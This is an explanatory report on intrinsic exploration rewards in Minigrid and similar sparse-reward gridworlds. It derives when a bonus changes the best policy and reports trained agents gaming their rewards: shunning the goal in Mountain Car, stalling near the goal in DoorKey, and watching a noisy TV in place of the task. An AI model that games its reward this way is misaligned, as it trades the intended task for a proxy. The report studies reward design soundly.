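# When intrinsic rewards for exploration conflict with the task in Minigrid and other sparse-reward gridworlds

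## What is Minigrid, and why are agents there given an intrinsic reward?

Minigrid is an open-source library of small two-dimensional grid worlds in which researchers train and test reinforcement-learning agents. In each world, the agent has a short task, such as walking to a green square or fetching a key to open a door. The environment gives a reward only when the agent completes the task. In the larger worlds, an untrained agent can act for a very long time without doing so, and until it succeeds it has no reward to learn from. Researchers therefore often add an intrinsic reward for exploring, which the training procedure computes. For example, the agent may be rewarded for reaching unfamiliar places or for encountering events it failed to predict.

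The environment's reward is usually called the extrinsic reward, and the added one the intrinsic reward, or bonus. The two are misaligned when the behaviour the intrinsic reward favours differs from the behaviour that earns the most extrinsic reward. An agent can then earn the bonus in ways that don't help with the task, and may finish the task late or not at all.

### One episode of DoorKey

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, through trial and reward. In DoorKey, one of Minigrid's standard levels, a wall with a locked door divides the board in two. The agent must pick up a key, unlock the door and reach a green goal square, according to the *Door Key* page of the Farama Foundation's official Minigrid documentation. It gets a reward only when it reaches the goal. Picking up the key and unlocking the door earn nothing, as Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni note in *The impact of intrinsic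 rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

The state of the world includes where the agent is, which way it faces, whether it is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. When the agent takes an action, such as turning left, the state changes. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability in each state. An attempt, called an episode, ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps.

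The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Used alone, the word refers only to extrinsic rewards. Learning algorithms usually use a discounted return, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly less than 1. Kayal and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward of 0.91 received 40 steps ahead adds 0.91 × 0.99^40, or about 0.61, to the discounted return.

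A value function gives the expected discounted return from each state if the agent follows its policy. For an agent that has mastered DoorKey, the value rises when it picks up the key and again when it reaches the open doorway, because each step brings it closer to the goal. An agent that has never reached the goal has a learned value function close to zero everywhere, so it values picking up the key no more than turning on the spot.

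Kayal and colleagues train their agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017. PPO runs the current policy for a while, compares what followed each action with the value function's prediction, and makes actions that did better than predicted more likely. It also clips each update to keep the new policy close to the one that gathered the data. If no episode in the batch has produced a reward, outcomes don't differ from predictions, so PPO has nothing to learn from.

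### The rules of the library

According to Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Minigrid & Miniworld*, the library began at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, and was intended mainly for graduate students who needed worlds they could understand and change quickly. It was originally called gym-minigrid. The Farama Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source reinforcement-learning software, now maintains it.

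Each level is a partially observable Markov decision process. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues define it by its sets of states, actions and observations, a discount factor, and functions that determine the next state, the reward and what the agent observes. By default, the current state and the action fully determine the next state, but users can add random actions with a wrapper.

"Partially observable" means that the agent receives only part of the state. In Minigrid, it receives a seven-by-seven square of tiles in the direction it is facing, and it cannot see through walls or closed doors. Three numbers describe each tile: the type of object on it, the object's colour and, for a door, whether it is open, closed or locked. The agent does not know its coordinates, so two places in a large bare room can look exactly the same to it. This problem is called state aliasing, and it matters for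 any bonus that tries to count how often the agent has been somewhere.

Every level has the same seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens a door, among other things) and done. Many have no use on a given level. The documentation marks "drop" and "done" as unused in DoorKey. In a level with nothing to carry or open, only turning and moving forward are useful.

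According to *Rank the Episodes* (2021), a paper on exploration in such worlds, most levels use procedural generation, which creates a different room for each episode. An agent gains little from memorising one route, since the key and the door will be elsewhere in the next episode.

The reward for success, which the Farama Foundation gives in the same form for all of these levels, is

reward = 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit),

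and failure pays 0. Success in a tenth of the allowed steps pays 0.91, and success on the very last step pays 0.1. The limit differs from level to level and is higher in larger worlds, as *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains.

The tighter that limit is, the more speed matters. *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning* (Andres, Villar-Rodriguez and Del Ser, 2022) uses MultiRoom levels, chains of rooms in which the agent has 20 steps for each room. With seven rooms the limit is 140 steps, and each extra step lowers the return by 0.9/140, or about 0.0064. Even perfect play falls well short of 1. Andres and colleagues put the best average return at 0.77 when the seven rooms have size 4 and at 0.65 when they have size 8, which by the formula means roughly 36 and 54 steps. On the 8×8 version of DoorKey,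 the maximum was around 0.95 in the runs reported in *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025). A return of 0.65 can therefore be perfect on one level and poor on another, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the level's maximum.

### Five levels

Empty is a bare room with the goal in one corner. According to the Farama Foundation's *Empty* page, the agent always starts in the opposite corner in the regular variants and at a random position each episode in the random ones. Kayal and colleagues use the regular 16×16 version as a control because the room is large but the agent only has to walk to the goal.

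DoorKey comes in sizes from 5×5 to 16×16. The task stays the same as the distances grow, so the 8×8 and 16×16 versions are useful to compare. The agent must get the key, open the door and then reach the goal, so it can see every tile on its side of the wall and still be no closer to a reward.

FourRooms has no objects to handle. According to the Farama Foundation's *Four Rooms* page, four gaps in the walls connect the four rooms, and the agent and the goal square both start in random places. The goal may be in view at the start or two rooms away.

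In RedBlueDoors the agent starts in a room with a red door on one side and a blue door on the other, and must open the red one first. Opening the blue door first ends the episode without a reward, whereas DoorKey has no penalty for acting in the wrong order. Kayal and colleagues write that the agent must remember whether it has opened the other door, because it cannot see behind itself, but the Farama Foundation's *Red Blue Door* page describes the level as "surprisingly" solvable without memory. Kayal and colleagues' results support the Foundation's view, because their best agents learned the level with a network that has no recurrent part to carry information from one step to the next.

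MultiRoom is a chain of rooms with closed doors between them and the goal in the last room. The official versions on the Farama Foundation's *Multi Room* page have two to six rooms. Researchers also build longer ones, which they label by the number and size of the rooms. For example, Andres and colleagues use MN7S8 for seven rooms of size 8. The agent has to open the doors one after another, because any door left shut blocks the rest of the chain.

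### Why random action rarely finds the goal

Before it has learned anything, an agent acts more or less at random, so it covers ground slowly. One of its seven equally likely actions moves it forward, and two turn it. On an open floor, its expected squared distance from the start grows by 2/7 per step. Half of that comes from the forward moves themselves, and half from the agent often moving forward again before it has turned. The agent is typically about five tiles from where it began after 100 steps and only about eleven after 400, even without walls to slow it further.

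In *Fourrooms-Random*, Younis published a dataset of just over a million random steps in FourRooms. The episodes average about 98 steps, enough for a random agent to drift about five tiles in a level where each room is eight tiles wide. The agent sometimes reaches the goal when it starts nearby, but it usually fails when the goal is on the far side of the grid.

DoorKey is harder because the agent can't reach the goal by wandering alone. It has to stand next to the key, face it, and take the one action in seven that picks it up. It then has to do the same at the door with a different action, pass through an opening one tile wide, and find the goal, all before the step limit. The probability of doing all this by chance is the product of the probabilities of each step, and the agent gets no reward for picking up the key or opening the door unless it also reaches the goal.

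Sparse reward alone does not make a level hard. In the 16×16 Empty room, Kayal and colleagues' no-bonus baseline (the same agent, trained on extrinsic reward alone) first reached the goal after about 15,000 steps on average, which is early in a 40-million-step training run. In the 16×16 DoorKey, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues trained their baseline ten times for 20.48 million steps each, and it never learned the task. Andres and colleagues chose MultiRoom levels that an agent without intrinsic reward fails to complete. The Farama Foundation calls MultiRoom "extremely difficult to solve using RL alone" and suggests starting with few rooms and adding more as the agent improves. An advantage of intrinsic rewards is that nobody needs to design such a sequence of levels.

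### Adding the intrinsic reward

The standard recipe is a sum. At every step the agent receives

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward,

and PPO or another algorithm trains the policy on the total. The bonus coefficient β (α in some papers) sets how heavily exploration weighs. It has to do two jobs at once, as Andres and colleagues explain. The raw numbers that different bonuses produce lie on different scales, and β brings them into a sensible range beside a task reward that never exceeds 1. It also fixes the balance between exploring and exploiting what the agent already knows.

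In practice, researchers choose β by trial. The right value varies widely across the six methods below, and can vary even for one method on one level. On FourRooms, Kayal and colleagues use a coefficient of 0.005 for a bonus that counts visits to states. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues tuned the same bonus by hand on the same level and settled on 1, which is 200 times as large. Their agent estimates extrinsic and intrinsic value with separate networks, which may account for some of the gap. The value of β alone is a poor guide to how strong a bonus is in someone else's code.

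### Six bonuses and what they pay for

The oldest idea is to count visits. A state-count bonus, which Villalobos-Arias and colleagues trace to Strehl and Littman (2008), gives the agent a reward of 1/√N(s′), where s′ is the state its action led to and N(s′) is the number of visits to that state so far. The reward is 1 on the first visit, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. It is meant to draw the agent to places it has rarely been, and it shrinks as they become familiar. In Minigrid the count is of the agent's observations, not its locations, so some new places count as old because they look the same as places already visited (state aliasing). When the input is full-colour images, nearly every view differs in some detail, so Kayal and colleagues have to compress the images into short codes before counting them.

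Curiosity replaces the count with surprise. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), from Pathak and colleagues in 2017, trains three networks alongside the policy. An embedding network turns each observation s into a list of features φ(s). An inverse model takes the features from before and after a step and predicts which action came between them. Training the embedding on this problem keeps the features that the agent's actions affect and discards those they do not, so that irrelevant changes in the scene should earn no bonus. A forward model f then takes φ(s) and the action a and predicts the features that come next. The bonus is the squared error of that prediction,

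‖f(φ(s), a) − φ(s′)‖².

Andres and colleagues use the same distance without squaring it. In both versions, a transition becomes predictable once the forward model has been trained on it many times, so the agent gets little intrinsic reward for it.

Random network distillation (RND), introduced by Burda and colleagues in 2018, also rewards prediction error, but its predictions don't use the agent's actions. One network, the target, has random weights that never change. Another, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's output on the observations the agent meets. The bonus is the remaining error, ‖predictor(s′) − target(s′)‖². The target's output has no meaning in itself, but the predictor does well only on the kind of observation it has trained on, so its error can stand in roughly for a visit count in worlds with too many states for a table.

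A policy-entropy bonus rewards the agent for the entropy of its policy in the current state, regardless of what it has seen before. The entropy is −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s and the sum runs over all actions. With seven actions, it ranges from zero, when the policy always picks the same action, to log 7 (about 1.95), when all actions are equally likely. The bonus is meant to keep the agent trying different actions. PPO's training objective normally includes a small entropy term already, but making entropy a reward goes further. The return then includes the policy's entropy in states the agent will reach later, so the agent can gain by heading for states where it acts at random.

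RIDE, short for Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration, comes from Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), who wanted a bonus suited to procedurally generated worlds, where an agent seldom meets exactly the same state twice. It uses an embedding φ learned in the same way as ICM's, but pays for the size of the change that a step brings about:

‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √n(s′),

where n(s′) counts visits to s′ within the current episode. An action that alters the features a good deal earns more than one that leaves them nearly as they were. The division is there because of actions that the agent can undo. Without it, an agent could open and shut one door for the whole episode and collect the full bonus each time.

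DIAYN (short for "Diversity is all you need") rewards an agent for behaving in ways that can be told apart. At the start of each episode, the training procedure draws a number z, called the skill, from a fixed set, and the policy takes z as an extra input for the whole episode. Another network, the discriminator q, is trained to infer z from the states the agent visits. The bonus is log q(z|s′) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill. Kayal and colleagues' experiments use ten equally likely skills, so the bonus is log 10, about 2.3, when the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 1, and zero when it gives all ten the same probability. The agent thus learns ten behaviours that lead to visibly different places.

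DIAYN was designed mainly for learning reusable skills rather than for exploration. Kayal and colleagues expected its bonus to conflict with the task reward if they added the two together, so they trained their DIAYN agents on the bonus alone for 25 million steps and then on the task reward alone for another 15 million.

### Lifelong and episodic bonuses

A lifelong bonus (called "global" in some papers) measures novelty against everything the agent has encountered since training began, while an episodic bonus measures it against the current episode only. Suppose the agent has visited a spot in front of the door 10,000 times in training but not yet in this episode. When it reaches that spot again, the lifelong count bonus is 0.01 and the episodic version, 1/√n(s′), is 1.

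The lifelong kind has the advantage that it can fade as the agent becomes familiar with the level. N(s′) grows and the prediction errors of ICM and RND shrink, until the total reward is close to the extrinsic reward alone. But the bonus may fade before the agent has found the goal. Andres and colleagues also point out that neighbouring states have similar lifelong counts late in training, so within one episode the bonus hardly distinguishes a tile the agent has just left from one it has not yet entered. Where moves are reversible, the agent may go back and forth between the few states where the bonus is still slightly larger.

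An episodic term removes that incentive because the second visit to a state in an episode earns a smaller bonus than the first. Several methods multiply a lifelong bonus by an episodic factor. This factor can be 1/√n(s′) or, more strictly, 1 on the first visit in the episode and 0 on every later one. Kayal and colleagues report a finding by Wang and colleagues that the episodic part seems to matter more than the lifelong part in procedurally generated worlds such as Minigrid. The drawback is that an episodic bonus doesn't shrink over training, so the agent can collect as much of it in an episode at the end of training as at the start.

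ICM, RND and the state count as defined above are lifelong bonuses. RIDE has an episodic denominator, and its numerator measures change instead of error, so further training does not push the numerator towards zero. The entropy and DIAYN bonuses do not measure novelty, either within an episode or over the whole of training, so familiarity with the level does not reduce them. An entropy bonus falls only if the policy becomes less random, and a DIAYN bonus tends to grow as the discriminator gets better at telling the skills apart.

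All six bonuses are meant to help the agent solve the task; seeing every tile or acting unpredictably is not a goal in itself. The main score in Kayal and colleagues' and Villalobos-Arias and colleagues' experiments is therefore the extrinsic return, which excludes the bonus. An agent that explores its half of a DoorKey board in every episode but never opens the door has an extrinsic return of zero, however large its bonus. But PPO trains the policy on the sum of the extrinsic and intrinsic rewards, and the policy that maximizes this sum may not maximize the extrinsic return.

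## How can an intrinsic reward change which policy is best?

Adding an intrinsic reward does no lasting harm if every policy that earns the largest sum of both rewards also earns the most extrinsic reward. It is enough to compare single actions to check this. Let Q_E(s, a) be the discounted extrinsic return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows an extrinsically best policy. Let Q_I(s, a) be the intrinsic return over the same steps, with the bonus coefficient already included. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, give the condition for no harm as

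argmax_a Q_E(s, a) = argmax_a [Q_E(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)]

in every state, at every time step and for every extrinsically best policy. Here argmax_a means the set of actions with the highest value. The actions that are best for the task must stay best once the bonus counts, and every worse action must stay worse.

Checking one action at a time is enough to tell whether a policy is still the best one after an intrinsic reward is added to the task reward. By a standard result in dynamic programming, if no single departure from a policy raises the return, no series of departures does either. If a single departure in one state raises the return from the summed rewards, the policy is no longer the best one for that sum.

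A large bonus can still meet the condition, as long as it does not reverse the ranking of the actions. But in Minigrid the actions differ little in value. Suppose the agent is facing the goal square and reaching it gives a reward of 1. Moving forward is worth 1, while pressing "toggle", which does nothing there, and then moving forward is worth γ, or 0.99. A bonus that favours toggling by more than 0.01 reverses the ranking, and a count bonus with β = 1 is still 0.1 on the hundredth visit to a state.

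The condition is slightly stricter than the task requires. When the goal is directly behind an agent, turning round to the left takes as many steps as turning round to the right. A bonus that favours one of these turns violates the condition, but the agent reaches the goal just as soon. A bonus is harmful when it changes the optimum, so that the best policy for the summed reward is not a best policy for the extrinsic reward.

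### When finishing pays less than carrying on

Reaching the goal ends the episode, and the agent can then collect no more bonus in it. Suppose the agent receives a constant bonus c on every step, and the goal pays 1. If the agent is one step from the goal, finishing now earns 1 + c. Never finishing earns

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ).

Never finishing is therefore better when c / (1 − γ) > 1 + c, which simplifies to c > (1 − γ)/γ. This threshold is close to 1 − γ when γ is near 1. At γ = 0.99 it is 0.0101, so a bonus of about a hundredth of the success reward is enough. At γ = 0.995 it is about 0.005.

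This threshold does not depend on the agent's distance from the goal. An agent 40 steps away collects the same bonuses on the way whether or not it then finishes the task, and it faces the same choice on arrival as an agent that started closer.

A step limit raises the threshold a little, because the bonuses also stop when time runs out. The change is negligible with the 640-step limit of the 8×8 DoorKey, but the 140-step limit of a seven-room MultiRoom level raises the threshold to about 0.0134. An agent that knew how many steps were left could earn more by waiting until the last permitted step to enter the goal, which would give it nearly all the bonus and a success reward of 0.1. Minigrid's observations contain no step counter, so an agent without memory can't time this.

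*Goal Hijacking*, an undated blog post, gives the same comparison for bonuses that vary. If the bonus at each step is at most R_max before it is multiplied by β, the total discounted bonus is at most β × R_max / (1 − γ), and a goal reward above that amount always exceeds it. For a count bonus with β = 1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 100, while Minigrid's success reward never exceeds 1. The agent can collect far less than this limit, however, because a count bonus shrinks with every visit.

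An entropy bonus is closer to the constant c, because an agent that keeps acting at random collects nearly the maximum bonus on every step. With seven actions the maximum is 1.95β, so at γ = 0.99 the threshold for changing which policy is best is β ≈ 0.0052. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues set β to 0.001 or less on every level, which is at most about a fifth of that threshold.

Agents do learn to avoid a goal for this reason. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) trained PPO agents on Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to reach a flag on the slope. The extrinsic reward is −1 for every step, up to 200 steps. They added a bonus equal to the car's distance from the lowest point of the valley. Early in training, the bonus helped the car climb further. By the end, the agents had learned to stay away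 from the flag and keep collecting the bonus, even though every extra step reduced their extrinsic reward.

### When it pays to wait

A bonus too small to make an agent give up the goal can still make it reach the goal more slowly. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) works this out for an episodic count bonus in the 8×8 DoorKey. The bonus is α/n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited a tile in the current episode. A tile counts as a new state once the agent has the key, but the direction the agent faces and the state of the door don't matter, so an agent that turns left and right on the spot is revisiting the same state.

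Suppose the agent is next to the goal, on a tile it has visited n times, including the present visit. It can finish now, or waste t steps and then finish. Wasting them is better if

1 − γ^t < α/(n + 1) + γα/(n + 2) + … + γ^(t−1) α/(n + t).

The left side is the loss from receiving a reward of 1 t steps later. The right side is the bonus collected in the meantime. The left side also equals (1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γ^(t−1)), so each wasted step has a price of 1 − γ, discounted in the same way as the bonus for that step. The agent gains by waiting for as long as the next visit pays more than 1 − γ:

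α/(n + 1) > 1 − γ.

Forbes and colleagues trained agents with three pairs of α and γ, which they chose so that their inequality would hold more often for some pairs than for others. The table applies the inequality to each pair. The thresholds were calculated for this report and do not appear in their paper.

| α | γ | Price of one wasted step | Bonus on visits 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Waiting one step pays if n is |
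|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.0025, 0.0017, 0.0013, 0.0010 | never |
| 0.02 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.0100, 0.0067, 0.0050, 0.0040 | 1 or 2 |
| 0.025 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.0125, 0.0083, 0.0063, 0.0050 | 1, 2 or 3 |

At α = 0.02, an agent that reaches the last tile before the goal for the first time should therefore waste two steps there before finishing, and at α = 0.025 it should waste three. In training, the agents with this bonus did take longer to finish in these two settings than in the first.

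An agent earns more reward by visiting new tiles than by standing still. A first visit earns the full α, which at α = 0.02 offsets the reward lost to four wasted steps, so a short detour over unvisited tiles can yield a higher return than going straight to the goal. At α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, even a first visit earns only half the reward lost to one extra step, and near the goal no detour increases the return.

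These calculations follow Forbes and colleagues' description, in which the success reward is 1 however long the agent takes. In Minigrid's documentation, the reward also falls by 0.9/640, or about 0.0014, with each step. Near the end of an efficient episode, waiting one step at γ = 0.995 then reduces the discounted reward by about 0.0061. The bonus still exceeds this loss when n is 1 or 2 at α = 0.02, and when n is 1, 2 or 3 at α = 0.025, so the thresholds in the table don't change.

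A wasted step loses less reward when the goal is further away, because discounting has already reduced the reward's value. If the goal is another 40 steps away, the loss per wasted step at γ = 0.995 falls from 0.005 to about 0.0041. With α = 0.02, the agent then gains by waiting on tiles it has visited up to three times, and with α = 0.025, up to five times. Even in the first setting, with α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the agent gains by waiting on a tile it has visited once if the goal is at least about 138 steps away, which is several times the length of an efficient episode in this level.

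But waiting also delays any bonuses that lie ahead, which the inequality leaves out. When these are included, a wasted step is worthwhile if its bonus exceeds (1 − γ) times everything the agent expects to collect by carrying on. At α = 0.02, twenty unvisited tiles on the route would add at most 0.4 to that total. This raises the threshold 40 steps from the goal back to about 0.006, so waiting is again worthwhile only on tiles visited once or twice. Distance from the goal makes waiting more attractive mainly where the agent has already visited the tiles ahead in that episode and has little bonus left to collect there.

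A higher γ gives an agent more reason to head for a distant goal. A goal 200 steps ahead is worth 0.13 at γ = 0.99 and 0.37 at γ = 0.995. But this increase in γ also halves the share of the goal's value lost to each wasted step, so the same bonus is more likely to change the best policy.

### Does the effect fade with training?

The thresholds in the table are for an episodic bonus, so they stay the same throughout training. A lifelong count bonus, β/√N after N visits, shrinks as visits accumulate, but whether it shrinks soon enough depends heavily on β.

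In the 8×8 DoorKey, a good agent finishes with a success reward of about 0.95. At γ = 0.99, wasting a step next to the goal costs 0.0095 through discounting and another 0.0014 because the success reward falls, or about 0.0109 in all. The bonus is larger than this as long as

N < (β / 0.0109)².

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues used β = 1 for their count bonus on this level, so by this arithmetic waiting next to the goal increases the agent's return until it has seen that state about 8,400 times. The number of visits scales with β², so a coefficient of 0.1 would reduce it to about 84. With β = 0.01, waiting never increases the return, because the bonus is only 0.01 even on the first visit. They used 0.01 on the 16×16 versions of Empty and DoorKey and 1 on FourRooms and RedBlueDoors. Within one experiment, the bonus could therefore favour delay for thousands of visits on some levels and almost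 never on others.

The calculation assumes that the agent receives the bonus unscaled. Some training code divides intrinsic rewards by their recent spread. That spread shrinks along with the raw bonus, so the agent may keep receiving a bonus of roughly the same size. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues list no such step among their settings, but they adapted code written for another exploration method. If that code rescales the bonus, the figure of 8,400 does not apply.

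The threshold applies to each state separately. Suppose an agent has passed in front of the goal 10,000 times but has entered one corner of the room only 100 times. With β = 1, entering the corner still gives a bonus of 0.1, enough to offset about nine steps of delay. The summed reward stops favouring detours only after the agent has visited such states often enough too. The 20.48 million steps of a training run, spread evenly, would give about 2,400 states 8,400 visits each. A level with a new layout in every episode may well have more distinct observations than that, since every position of the wall, key and door produces new views.

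Prediction-error bonuses have no such formula, because their size depends on how fast a network learns. In another gridworld experiment, Forbes and colleagues set an RND predictor's learning rate to 10⁻⁶, because a faster predictor might have reduced the bonus to nearly zero and removed the conflict they wanted to study. RND can therefore be harmless late in training or distracting throughout, depending on a learning rate that has nothing to do with the task. An ICM bonus doesn't fade for events the agent can't learn to predict. Minigrid's rules are deterministic by default, but an agent opening a door in a newly generated level can't know what is behind it.

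Lidayan and colleagues prove that, for some bonuses, there is a point in training after which any policy that is best for the summed reward is almost best for the extrinsic reward. Roughly, the bonus has to reward increases in a quantity that never falls and has an upper limit, such as the number of different states seen so far in training. As this quantity nears its limit, the most that any policy can gain from it falls towards zero. The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length. In Minigrid they don't, so when an episode ends early, the training procedure has to add the bonus terms for the missing steps. The theorem doesn't cover the 1/√N bonus in its usual form because, although each single bonus shrinks, the running total for a state has no upper limit (it is roughly 2√N).

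An entropy bonus may never fade. Lidayan and colleagues tested one on a machine with 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10. The bonus was ten times the entropy of the last ten pulls. Pulling ten different levers in a row earns a bonus of about 23 per pull (using natural logarithms), more than twice the reward from the right lever. The agents alternated between the right lever and others, so they earned less extrinsic reward than if they had always pulled the right one. Agents that received a bonus based on the number of different levers tried so far settled on the right lever.

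### A changed optimum and unfinished learning

An agent may finish training with a poor policy because the intrinsic reward has changed which policy is best, or because the best policy is unchanged and training stopped before the agent learned it. Longer training can help if the best policy is unchanged, but if it has changed, longer training may bring the agent closer to a policy that wastes steps.

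The coefficient sometimes shows whether a bonus changed which policy is best or the agent just hadn't finished learning. On RedBlueDoors, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues used β = 0.000001 for the entropy bonus. An agent that acted at random forever would collect a total discounted bonus of less than 0.0002. Wasting one step before success loses around 0.01, and failing the level loses nearly the whole success reward, so the bonus can't make a failing policy the best one unless the code enlarges it. The agents with this bonus still converged to a poor policy, which tended to open the red door and then ignore the blue one, and this suggests that their learning was unfinished.

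A bonus that small can still affect what the agent learns. Many implementations of PPO rescale the estimated gains from different actions so that their spread is the same in every batch. Before the agent has found the goal, these estimates differ only because of the bonus, and rescaling enlarges even tiny differences to the usual spread. The agent may then learn behavior that makes a first success less likely. A low β keeps the bonus from changing which policy is best, but it may do little for an agent that hasn't yet received an extrinsic reward.

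Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also trained agents on versions of their bonuses that provably leave the best policies unchanged, and these agents too ended up behaving differently from the no-bonus baseline. They suggest that agents in practice may lack the time or resources to reach the optimum that the proof describes. They also expect a diminishing bonus, such as one based on state counts, to lead to the optimal policy given enough training. The calculation above partly supports this, but "enough" may mean thousands of visits to every state whose bonus could draw the agent away from the task.

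Incomplete training can also hide a change in the optimal policy. Stalling for exactly two steps on each new tile gains the agent only a few thousandths of a point each time, so the agent may master the task long before it learns to stall, and training may end before then. A bonus that changes the optimal policy can still be worth keeping. If an agent without a bonus never finds the goal, an agent that stalls on the way but reaches it has a higher task return.

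### Which rewards can an agent hack?

The no-harm condition concerns only the best policies. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses a broader test that compares every pair of policies in a chosen set. Two reward functions are hackable relative to that set if one policy in it has a higher expected return than another under the first function but a lower expected return under the second. For an agent with a bonus, the two functions to compare are the extrinsic reward and the summed reward.

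The DoorKey bonus with α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99 passes the first test, since it never makes waiting near the goal worthwhile, but it fails this one. Suppose one policy reaches the goal in one episode out of a hundred and stands still in the others, while another never reaches the goal but begins each episode by walking over fifteen new tiles. The first has the higher extrinsic return, because the second's is zero. Under the summed reward, however, the first earns about 0.03, roughly three-quarters of it from the bonus for standing still, and the second earns about 0.07 from its opening walk alone. The extrinsic and summed rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so they are hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense.

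Such a reversal between two bad policies can do harm because training doesn't always end at the best policy. An agent has to pass through many bad policies to get there, and the summed reward determines which of them it keeps. In this example, it keeps the policy that never succeeds. This may still be a good choice, because an agent that walks around is more likely to find the key than one that stands still. The definition identifies conflicts between the rewards but doesn't distinguish those that help the agent learn from those that hold it back.

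### When a bonus misstates the value of exploring

Lidayan and colleagues offer a way to make that distinction. They treat learning itself as a decision problem, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Its state has two parts: the agent's physical state s, and the history h of everything it has observed so far. An ideal learner begins with beliefs about which levels it might be in, revises them as it goes, and acts to maximize the reward it expects over the whole of its learning. Let V*(s, h) be the return this learner can expect from s with history h, and let h₀ be its history at the outset, before it has learned anything. Then

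value of opportunity = V*(s, h₀),

value of information = V*(s, h) − V*(s, h₀).

The value of opportunity and the value of information add up to V*(s, h). The value of opportunity is what the agent's position would be worth to a learner with only its initial beliefs. For example, if the goal is known, a state three steps from it has a higher value of opportunity than a state thirty steps away. The value of information is the extra return the learner can expect because of what it has found out. Searching part of a maze and finding nothing has positive value of information, since less of the maze remains to be searched. Watching a screen of random images has none, because nothing on it helps the learner increase its return.

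Ordinary algorithms such as PPO choose actions as if the agent would learn nothing more, so they undervalue information. A bonus for novelty or surprise can help by partly correcting this, but it becomes harmful when its size no longer matches the value of the information.

Each kind of bonus uses a different proxy for that worth, and Lidayan and colleagues describe where each one goes wrong. Prediction error is useful when surprising events teach the agent something that helps with the task, but not when they are random or irrelevant. A visit count fails when the environment has an endless number of new but useless states. An entropy bonus is meant to reveal more by making the agent try more actions, but an agent that acts too randomly seldom gets far enough to see anything new. Rewards for distinct skills, such as DIAYN's, are useful only if the differences between the skills matter for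 the task.

Minigrid's FourRooms level puts the goal in a new place in each episode, so even an expert has to search for it, and entering unseen rooms remains useful. Once the goal is in view, looking into the remaining rooms has no value, but the count bonus for their tiles is as large as before. The episodic bonus is therefore roughly the right size until the agent sees the goal, and too large afterwards. In the Empty level with a fixed start and goal, an expert has nothing left to find out, so an episodic bonus is too large from the first step.

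A bonus can also misstate opportunity. In Mountain Car, the distance from the bottom of the valley was meant to show how close the car was to success, but Lidayan and colleagues judge it too weak a signal. Mistaken bonuses can also cause too little exploration. In another of their experiments, a training procedure had to learn a strategy for dividing ten pulls between two slot machines, which paid out with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The bonus was the number of pulls so far on whichever machine had paid out first. The resulting strategy stuck too closely to that machine, even when it was the worse one and had paid first by luck, and never reached the best possible result.

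The account is hard to turn into a measurement because computing V* for a Minigrid level would mean planning over every history the agent might have, which is feasible only for tiny problems. V* also depends on which levels the learner expects to meet. The account includes the reward an agent gives up while learning, whereas the no-harm condition concerns only the policy that is best in the end. Lidayan and colleagues note that their ideal learner sometimes stops exploring before it has found that policy, because with heavy discounting it would give up more reward by searching than it could expect to gain.

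## What do agents do instead of the task under each kind of intrinsic reward?

What an agent does instead of the task depends on what its bonus measures. Researchers have studied this by planting distractions or by recording where agents spend their time. Two comparisons in Minigrid include heatmaps of how often an agent occupied each tile. Kayal and colleagues mapped the tiles agents visited during 10 million steps of training on one fixed layout per level, so their maps mix early exploration with what the agents finally learned. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues saved their agents after 5% and 100% of training and ran each one for 5,000 steps on a chosen layout. The maps from their fully trained agents are better evidence of what an agent still does at the end of training.

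### Prediction error and the noisy TV

The best-known distraction for a curious agent is the "noisy TV", a screen that shows a random image whenever the agent takes a certain action. Burda and colleagues described the problem in 2018. ICM's forward model cannot learn to predict a random image, so the bonus at the screen stays high while it falls everywhere else.

Lidayan and colleagues reduced the problem to a row of eight positions, numbered 0 to 7. The agent starts at 0, and the only task reward is at 7. It can step left, step right or watch TV. Watching does nothing except at positions 1 and 2, where it puts the agent on one of those two at random. The forward model predicts the position that has most often followed the same action in the same place. It predicts every ordinary step correctly after seeing it once, but at positions 1 and 2 it predicts the result of watching TV wrongly half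 the time, however long it trains.

The bonus is η/2 times the distance between the predicted and actual positions, where η sets its size, so watching the TV earns η/4 per step on average. Episodes last eight steps. With η = 4, an agent can step right once, watch the TV for the rest of the episode and collect a bonus of about 7, before discounting. Walking to the task reward takes seven steps and earns no bonus once the model has learned the way. Whenever η was 4 or more, the agent reliably ended up watching the TV and earned almost no task reward. At position 3, it valued a step back towards the TV more than a step towards the goal.

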